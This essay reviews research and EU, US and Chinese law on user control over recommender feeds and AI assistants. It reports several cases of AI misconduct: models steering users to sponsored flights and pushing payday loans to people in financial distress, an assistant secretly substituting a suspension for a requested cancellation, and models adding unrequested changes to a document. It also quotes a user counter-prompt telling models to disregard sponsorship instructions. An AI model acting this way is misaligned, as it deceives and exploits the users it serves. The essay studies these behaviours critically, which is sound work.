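Many people also struggle to describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who had answered an interviewer's questions preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed by 48% to 29%. Those who filled in a structured description themselves were almost evenly split, at 33% to 28%. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) tested several sets of controls in two small studies and found that people's experience depended less on how many controls they had than on whether they could verify what the controls had done and fix mistakes.

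Users can also have someone other than the platform rank the posts they see. Bluesky, a social network with an open protocol, lets anyone publish a custom feed. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a program that builds one from a written request. The program chooses which accounts, feeds and hashtags to draw on, scores each post against the request, and orders the posts by the user's priorities. Most custom feeds rely on a few people's work. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), an interview study, reports that one free tool accounts for a sizable share of all custom feeds on Bluesky, so many feeds could suffer if its developer stopped working on it.

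Outsiders can re-rank posts on closed platforms with a browser extension. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* for 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned people to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. People assigned to them spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

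The experiment shows that outsiders can re-rank several feeds at once without driving users away. But it is weak evidence about user control because participants didn't choose their ranking and the extension didn't work in phone apps.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Since few people use the controls, some companies ask a sample of users short questions and predict how everyone else would answer. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Videos with a high predicted rating get a modest boost. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and engagement rose by 5.2%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that satisfaction and watch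 time increased in a seven-day trial on another short-video platform.

These results suggest that companies can give more weight to users' answers without losing money. But a video can match an interest that someone doesn't want to have. In April, for example, Ana would probably have given her food videos the highest rating.

The choice of survey question therefore matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared several questions at Meta and favoured asking people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted whether people came back the next day better than answers to other questions did, and ranking by this measure increased engagement and retention in a 14-day trial. But someone who wishes they could stop using the platform, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, could truthfully answer "very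 likely". Bakhshi and colleagues also asked whether a video had been worth the viewer's time, which seems closer to a considered preference. Answers to the two questions overlapped only partly, with a correlation of 0.63.

A change that serves users better may reduce engagement at first. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes what happened when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. A company that relied on a three-week test might have dropped the change. It is less clear what YouTube would have done if watch time had stayed down.

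Ranking by stated preference narrowed people's feeds in Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, but it doesn't have to. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who curated their own news feeds kept a similar level of exposure to opposing political views.

### Questions, pauses and withheld verdicts

An assistant can support deliberation by asking what matters to the user before recommending anything, showing her a good alternative, making her wait, or setting out considerations without giving a verdict. HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025) measures six such behaviors, including asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. It found low to moderate support for agency in the assistants tested. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. Language models simulated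 the users and graded the answers, so the benchmark doesn't show whether these behaviors help real people choose well.

Cognitive forcing is a stricter approach, in which a system makes people think before they can rely on its advice. It might ask for their own answer first or delay showing the AI's. In a 2021 experiment that Yang cites, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that this reduced overreliance on AI more than explaining the advice did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its designs by user ratings would tend to drop the most effective ones.

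Yang's experiment with letters shows that friction can also stop people from finishing a task. Participants asked a scripted assistant to write a letter cancelling an imaginary investment. When it did so immediately, 88.3% sent the letter. When it first asked whether they wanted to hear its view, 60.7% sent one. When it questioned the decision without asking permission, the share was between 46.8% and 59.6%. Every letter sent under these conditions cancelled the investment.

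That drop may not be entirely bad. Even among people whose assistant simply complied, 43.3% said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment rather than cancel it. Some of those who sent nothing may have welcomed the pause, while others may just have been annoyed. Yang reasonably concludes that assistants should save such pauses for decisions with high enough stakes.

Feeds can also prompt people to reflect, as *Compass* (2026) does. Its users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than people with an ordinary feed did, but neither difference was statistically significant. They made 73 of their 92 adjustments in the feed rather than on a separate settings page, which suggests that people use controls more when they are already looking at the place where the controls appear.

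A prompt can backfire if the recommender learns from people's reactions to it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Among users who got the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. This was probably because the clips revealed an interest in celebrities that the system had underestimated, so it recommended more celebrity videos. A platform that wants to help people stop scrolling could exclude their reactions to such messages from the recommender's training data.

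### Counter-prompts

Users can change how an assistant treats them by adding their own instructions. In May 2026, *Just Ask for a Table* tested four additions to a user's request for a flight, each at most thirty tokens (the word fragments that language models process). As in Wu and colleagues' flight test, the company's instructions favoured sponsored airlines. The table shows how often the models recommended a sponsored flight.

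| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

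The request for a table almost eliminated the steering, though one of the open models still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time. The request reduced steering more than a company's instruction to serve only the customer, which cut GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

The table itself may matter less than the paper's title suggests, because the user also told the assistant to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open models that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. The instruction is enough to reject a sponsored flight that costs twice as much, but it would be less useful for choosing a novel or a therapist, where price isn't the main consideration. A table also can't include options the company left out, and a user won't think to ask for one unless she already suspects steering.

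Harmful products are a more serious exception. When a user described being in financial distress, the two OpenAI models promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. *Just Ask for a Table* argues that neither better requests nor price comparison would protect such a user, who isn't in a position to shop around. The experiment tried the added requests only on flights, so this claim is untested. But it is plausible, because a table of payday lenders could still steer someone towards a loan she would be better off without.

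### Control over memory

Some assistants let users view, correct or delete the information saved from earlier conversations. Ana could delete her calorie target this way, if she realised it was affecting which restaurants she saw. But deleting one fact may not be enough if the assistant has also drawn conclusions from it or can still read the conversation it came from.

In October 2026 Yang tested how strongly earlier conversation affects whether models follow a new instruction. Six models each talked with a simulated executive about an employee he had removed. The executive then asked for a message that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to reinstate the employee. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45. Of the messages the six models wrote, 36% contained changes the executive hadn't asked for.

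When Yang gave five of the models the same instructions in a new conversation, they wrote the message all 130 times. Starting over may therefore work better than arguing with an assistant. The experiment covered only history within a single conversation, and whether saved memories have the same effect remains untested. Yang recommends that assistants treat their picture of a user as provisional and get the user's explicit approval before departing from the user's instructions in a document. An expiry date on saved preferences would also help. After three months, Ana's assistant could ask whether she still wanted a calorie target, instead of waiting for her to find the setting.

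### Feeling autonomous and being autonomous

Researchers often use self-determination theory to test whether these designs support autonomy. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed the theory around three basic needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness, which means feeling connected to others. Researchers usually measure autonomy with questionnaires. They might ask how much choice people feel they have in what they do, or why they do it. "Because I value it" counts as a more autonomous reason than "because others would be disappointed". To measure autonomy support, researchers ask whether a teacher, doctor or app offers choices and takes the person's point of view into account.

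Such questionnaires measure felt autonomy, which matters in its own right because people rarely do well when they feel controlled. But felt autonomy can differ from actual autonomy. All three versions of Ana would report in December that they eat as they choose. In Yang's experiment, people rated how much the assistant had questioned their decision on a 7-point scale. Those whose assistant had secretly replaced their cancellation with a suspension gave it 2.57, almost the same as the 2.52 from those who got the letter they had asked for. Assistants that raised their doubts openly scored at least 4, although they left the decision to the user. A company that tried only to make people feel unpressured could therefore end up preferring the hidden substitution to open disagreement. It should also test whether people can notice a change they didn't want and reverse it.

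### Whether encouraging reflection is paternalistic

Someone who watches clips after a hard day may not want an app to ask whether this is a good use of her time. The question implies that she should be doing something else, and it gives the preferences she forms on reflection an authority she may not accept. The designer also decides what she should reflect on. When Ana's assistant asked about calories, it was in a way prompting reflection.

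The usual reply is that users can choose these designs and switch them off. Most people in the phone experiment set binding limits on their own use, and when Yang's assistant asked 61 people for permission to share its view, 37 agreed. If a person asks for help with a goal of her own, the help isn't paternalistic just because it sometimes gets in her way. One programmer in Yang's collection of public reports wanted to learn, so he had told an assistant not to write complete code for him. He later asked for some anyway and was delighted when the assistant declined.

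This reply protects people who know they want help, but it does little for Sheltered Ana, who sees nothing to reflect on. A company could reach her by turning the prompts on by default. That would be a nudge, though a fairly mild one if users could turn the prompts off permanently with one click. It would still need a better justification than consent, such as evidence that most people who try the prompts keep them.

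People may also use the right to revoke a limit just when they wanted it to hold. If Ana can lift a midnight limit at midnight, it won't do much, but if she can never lift it, her earlier decision overrides what she wants now. A reasonable compromise is to let her cancel the limit at any time but have the change take effect the next morning.

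## What the law requires

Most of these controls exist only because companies chose to offer them, and a company can withdraw a control or make it hard to find. A law can require companies to offer such controls. The European Union (EU) has some of the most detailed rules, so suppose Ana lives there. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, its Digital Services Act covers online platforms, and its AI Act covers AI systems, including both recommenders and assistants. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

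| Rule | What it provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Access to one's own data, and safeguards against automated decisions | Since May 2018 |
| China's rules on algorithmic recommendation | A way to switch off personalised recommendations, among other things | Since March 2022 |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 20, 21, 25 to 27 and 38 | A ban on deceptive interfaces, disclosure, complaints and, on the largest platforms, a feed without profiling | Since February 2024, or August 2023 for the first platforms designated as very large |
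| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | Since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Notices about chatbots and AI-generated content | Since August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanations of decisions that involve high-risk AI | Since August 2026, but probably with little effect until December 2027 |
| Digital Fairness Act | New consumer rules on manipulative and addictive design | Proposed in November 2026, not yet law |

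### Bans on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans a manipulative system only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
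4. The result is significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to be.

A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban can cover manipulative techniques that a system learned in training without anyone intending it to, even though the ban uses the word "purposefully".

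Ana's complaint would fail on harm, because the threshold is serious damage to health or finances, and she is healthy and can afford her groceries. The Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, so a woman who developed an eating disorder after a year of similar videos would have a better case. She would still have to show that the feed used a manipulative technique and that she wouldn't have eaten this way without it.

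Most everyday steering doesn't cause the significant harm needed to trigger the ban. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot steered many people to sponsored books, but choosing a different book did them no significant harm. A high threshold makes sense because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and a vaguer ban could deter harmless personalisation. But it also means the ban doesn't cover the wrong Renzo describes, in which a company uses someone's own reasoning for the company's ends and she is content with the result.

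Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, distort their behaviour, and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the system uses no manipulative technique. The Commission's guidelines give the example of targeting people in severe financial difficulty with advertisements for predatory financial products. An assistant that promotes payday loans to users who say they are in financial distress, as the models in *Just Ask for a Table* did, could well break this rule.

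Formal enforcement of these bans began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The EU's AI Office supervises compliance when one company develops both an assistant and the model behind it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets the office order companies to explain their systems, give access to them and keep relevant data. The office has five years to act, but for a continuing infringement that period starts only when the infringement ends, which is useful against slow influence that people may notice late.

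Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has no harm threshold. Platforms must not design or run their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Examples include repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it. The article doesn't apply to practices already covered by the GDPR or the EU's main consumer law, so it excludes many of the most common tricks.

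It is unclear whether Ana could use Article 25 to challenge the ranking itself. The order of a feed is arguably part of how a platform organises its interface, but the article's examples concern menus, prompts and buttons. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for breaching this article. X had sold blue checkmarks that misled users about whether it had verified an account. A false impression of that kind is much easier to prove than a gradual change in what someone wants.

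### Duties to disclose

Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, platforms must state in their terms and conditions the main parameters their recommenders use, why those parameters matter most, and how users can change them. A user could learn from these terms that their viewing history affects their feed, but not how their own feed had changed, because a platform can comply by giving all its users the same text.

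The rules on advertising are more specific. Article 26 requires platforms to label each advertisement, name whoever it is for and whoever paid for it, and give the main reasons why this user is seeing it. Users can therefore learn who has an interest in an advertisement and some of the personal data used to target it. But most of the videos that changed Ana's habits weren't advertisements. Nobody paid to show them to her, and the platform profited only because she kept watching.

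Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Developers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, though an amending regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Neither duty requires developers to disclose an assistant's objective or who pays for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that telling people only that a persuader is a chatbot may not weaken its influence.

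Auditors are better placed than users, at least for feeds. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, and the detailed rules for doing so took effect in October 2025. With this data, researchers could check whether people who start with workout clips tend to end up with feeds full of dieting content.

### Rights to choose

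Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or interests. The version without profiling might be a chronological feed or a list of what is popular nearby.

In 2025 the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over how it offered this choice. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but users struggled to find them, and the profiled feed returned when users reopened the apps. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option direct and simple for Dutch users and to preserve their choice. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The court considered that a choice that doesn't last conflicts with the Act's aim of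 giving users real autonomy and control. This was an interim ruling in urgent proceedings, and Meta appealed.

Ana could exercise this right today, but it would have helped her more in February. X's algorithm changed whom people followed. If Ana's has similarly led her to follow twenty dieters since then, her feed may still be about dieting even without profiling.

China gives users somewhat finer control. Since March 2022, services that use algorithmic recommendation have had to offer either results that ignore a user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch the recommendations off. They must also let users choose or delete the tags used to personalise recommendations, so Ana could remove "dieting" and keep "swimming". The same regulations forbid recommendation models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. But they also require companies to promote what the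 government considers mainstream values, and users have less control over this than over personalisation.

### Rights to contest

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only in certain cases, such as with the person's explicit consent. In most of these cases, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

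The Court of Justice of the European Union has read "decision" broadly. In December 2023 it held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score that a lender draws on strongly. If the court had treated only the lender as making a decision, a person like Rosa, the refused loan applicant, might have been unable to challenge either company effectively.

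In February 2025 the court ruled on what such a person can learn under Article 15. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone wouldn't be enough. It suggested that a company could give a counterfactual explanation, though such an explanation is only weak evidence that the decision was wrong. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

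Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports stronger grounds. They read the right to give one's point of view as a right to submit evidence the bank never considered, and think a right to explanation may include trying alternative details in the model. This reading is plausible, but they offer it as an argument, not as settled law. They accept that it could be expensive for companies and expose proprietary information.

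Rights written for decisions usually don't cover recommendations. No single video in Ana's feed had a significant effect on her. A chatbot's advice can affect a user much more, but she then decides for herself, so the decision isn't solely automated. SCHUFA didn't formally decide anything either, but the lender used its score to decide about somebody else, whereas Ana uses advice to decide about her own life. If a court treated every influential answer as a decision, it would also have to apply these rights to maps and restaurant guides.

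European data protection authorities have said, however, that targeted advertising can sometimes have a significant effect, for example when someone in financial difficulty regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans. An assistant that buys groceries also comes closer to making a decision, since a purchase has legal effects, but Ana arranged for it to do this and can check the basket.

The GDPR gives her rights that are more useful and don't depend on a decision. Under Article 15 she can obtain a copy of her personal data, including her viewing history and any interests the company has inferred. This copy is the closest thing to a record that would show whether she is Settled Ana or Recoiling Ana, but the company doesn't have to summarise the data by month or show her what a different feed would have contained. She can also have inaccurate data corrected and, in many circumstances,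 have data erased, which should be enough to deal with the old calorie target.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that uses the system owes this explanation, not the developer. The right covers decisions based on systems that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The July amendment postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027. It didn't explicitly postpone Article 86, but people will probably struggle to rely on the article before then. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add the recommenders of very large social media platforms to the high-risk list, but the final Act left them out.

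The complaint system in the Digital Services Act doesn't cover Ana's situation either. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain when a platform removes their posts, restricts the posts' visibility or suspends their accounts, and the platform can't let software alone decide the complaint. Under Article 21, they can go to an independent dispute settlement body, although its decisions aren't binding. A man whose dieting video the platform demotes for breaking its rules can therefore demand a review, but Ana can't demand one of the platform's choice to show her hundreds of such videos.

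### Rules on addictive design

European law deals with feeds like Ana's mainly by making companies examine how the feeds affect users as a group. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to people's well-being, and to consider how their recommenders contribute. TikTok promised to withdraw from the EU a rewards programme that gave users points for activities such as watching videos, and the Commission made that promise binding in August 2024. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the Act because the company hadn't adequately dealt with the risk of compulsive use. Under this approach, no user has to prove that her own tastes changed, but she gets no remedy either.

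The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would apply to products that encourage compulsive use, by design or in a way the company could reasonably foresee. According to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), adults could switch off autoplay and other uninterrupted consumption, notifications unrelated to their own activity, rewards for using a service more often or at set times, and features that simulate personal relationships. Minors should not have these features at all. The switch for simulated relationships could also affect AI assistants. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, reports that it would cover persistent prompts to keep talking to a chatbot.

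Switching off autoplay would help someone who watches the next clip without thinking, like the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but it wouldn't change which clip comes next. Personalised ranking isn't among the four categories, so Ana's feed would still be about food, though it would pause more often.

Some members of the European Parliament think an off switch leaves too much to users. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt objected that the Commission was making users responsible for resisting apps whose design undermines their choices. Her Social Democratic group wants recommendations without personalisation to be the default. The evidence on defaults suggests this would affect many more people than a switch in a menu would. But people who benefit from personalised recommendations, as the journalist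 Ellie House did, might never turn them on.

A French report made similar proposals for assistants a day before the Commission published its own. Entrevue's *Macron veut encadrer l’IA pour empêcher que les enfants soient exposés* gives the report's title as *Protéger sans empêcher* ("protecting without preventing"). The report contains eighteen recommendations by nine experts who held 55 hearings. France's AI and Digital Council set up the group at the government's request. One of its stated aims is to preserve people's autonomy in making decisions, according to Boursorama's *IA générative : des experts appellent Macron à mieux protéger les utilisateurs* (2026).

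The experts want any features that simulate human emotions, flatter users excessively or suggest an exclusive relationship to be switched off by default, according to KultureGeek's *Une commission veut encadrer les chatbots IA en France*. They also propose banning, as an unfair commercial practice, designs that simulate empathy, guilt or jealousy to create attachment or commercial dependence, according to ABC Color's *Usar chatbots para redactar podría reducir un 55% las facultades cognitivas* (2026). Judging a design by its purpose seems sensible, because warmth isn't always a trick, as Angela's account of her chatbot suggests. But a regulator would need internal documents or experiments to show why a company made its assistant warm.

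The United States has no general federal law on feeds or addictive design, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. States have concentrated on children. New York, for example, passed a law in 2024 to stop platforms giving minors addictive personalised feeds without a parent's consent.

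American rules on ranking also have to respect freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform as engaging in protected expression when it applies its own content standards to a feed. The Court expressly left open whether this also holds for a feed that responds only to how users behave. Ana's feed is close to that kind, so an American legislature might have more freedom to regulate it than a feed whose editors promote what they think people should see.

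### An assistant paid to promote a product

Suppose a hotel chain pays the company behind Ana's assistant to recommend its hotels. If the assistant presents these recommendations as neutral advice, the company is probably already breaking European consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders from hiding the commercial purpose of what they tell consumers when this is likely to affect a purchase. Since 2022 it has also banned search results that don't clearly disclose payments for a higher position. American law is similar. The FTC can treat undisclosed promotion as deceptive, and its endorsement guides call for disclosing payments the audience wouldn't expect.

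A clear label may satisfy these rules, even if it does little to reduce the steering. Other rules against misleading consumers might cover an assistant that unfairly disparages rival hotels. It would be harder to act against one that asks only about features where the sponsor's hotels are strong, because every question and answer could be honest.

The Digital Fairness Act would require an assistant that can make purchases to have Ana choose, on first use, whether to confirm every contract, only some of them, such as those above a price she sets, or none. If the company is paid for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, the assistant would have to disclose this and get her confirmation, whichever setting she had chosen. William Fry points out that an assistant funded by subscriptions could book a hotel by itself, while one funded by sponsors would have to stop and ask. This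 would make sponsored assistants less convenient, which gives companies a reason to avoid sponsorship.

The law firm Bristows, cited in CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, thinks the wording leaves it unclear whether a commission paid only after a completed sale counts as payment for proposing the contract. If such a commission is neither that kind of payment nor a conflict of interest, a company could avoid the duty by changing when it gets paid. Confirmation also might not protect Ana from persuasion, since Salvi and colleagues' shoppers made the final choice themselves too.

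Better access to evidence might deter companies more than another notice would. Under the proposal, courts and authorities could order a company to disclose how an online practice works, subject to protection for trade secrets. Consumers, organisations and competitors could all bring claims, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Ana lacks the money and knowledge to seek the instructions that the hotel chain's partner gave its assistant, but a rival travel service could try to obtain them.

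Ana might prefer an independent assistant with no sponsors, but online shops could refuse to deal with it, because nothing in the proposal obliges them to admit outside agents. Amazon has fought this issue in the American courts against Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops for users. In August 2026 an appeal court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won. The court held, on the evidence so far, that under the federal computer fraud law the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems.

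The French experts would also let users see what an assistant has inferred about them, such as their health, politics and finances. Users could contest those inferences and refuse their commercial use. Ana could then find out whether her assistant had classified her as a dieter, and stop a hotel chain from using that to sell her a week at a spa.
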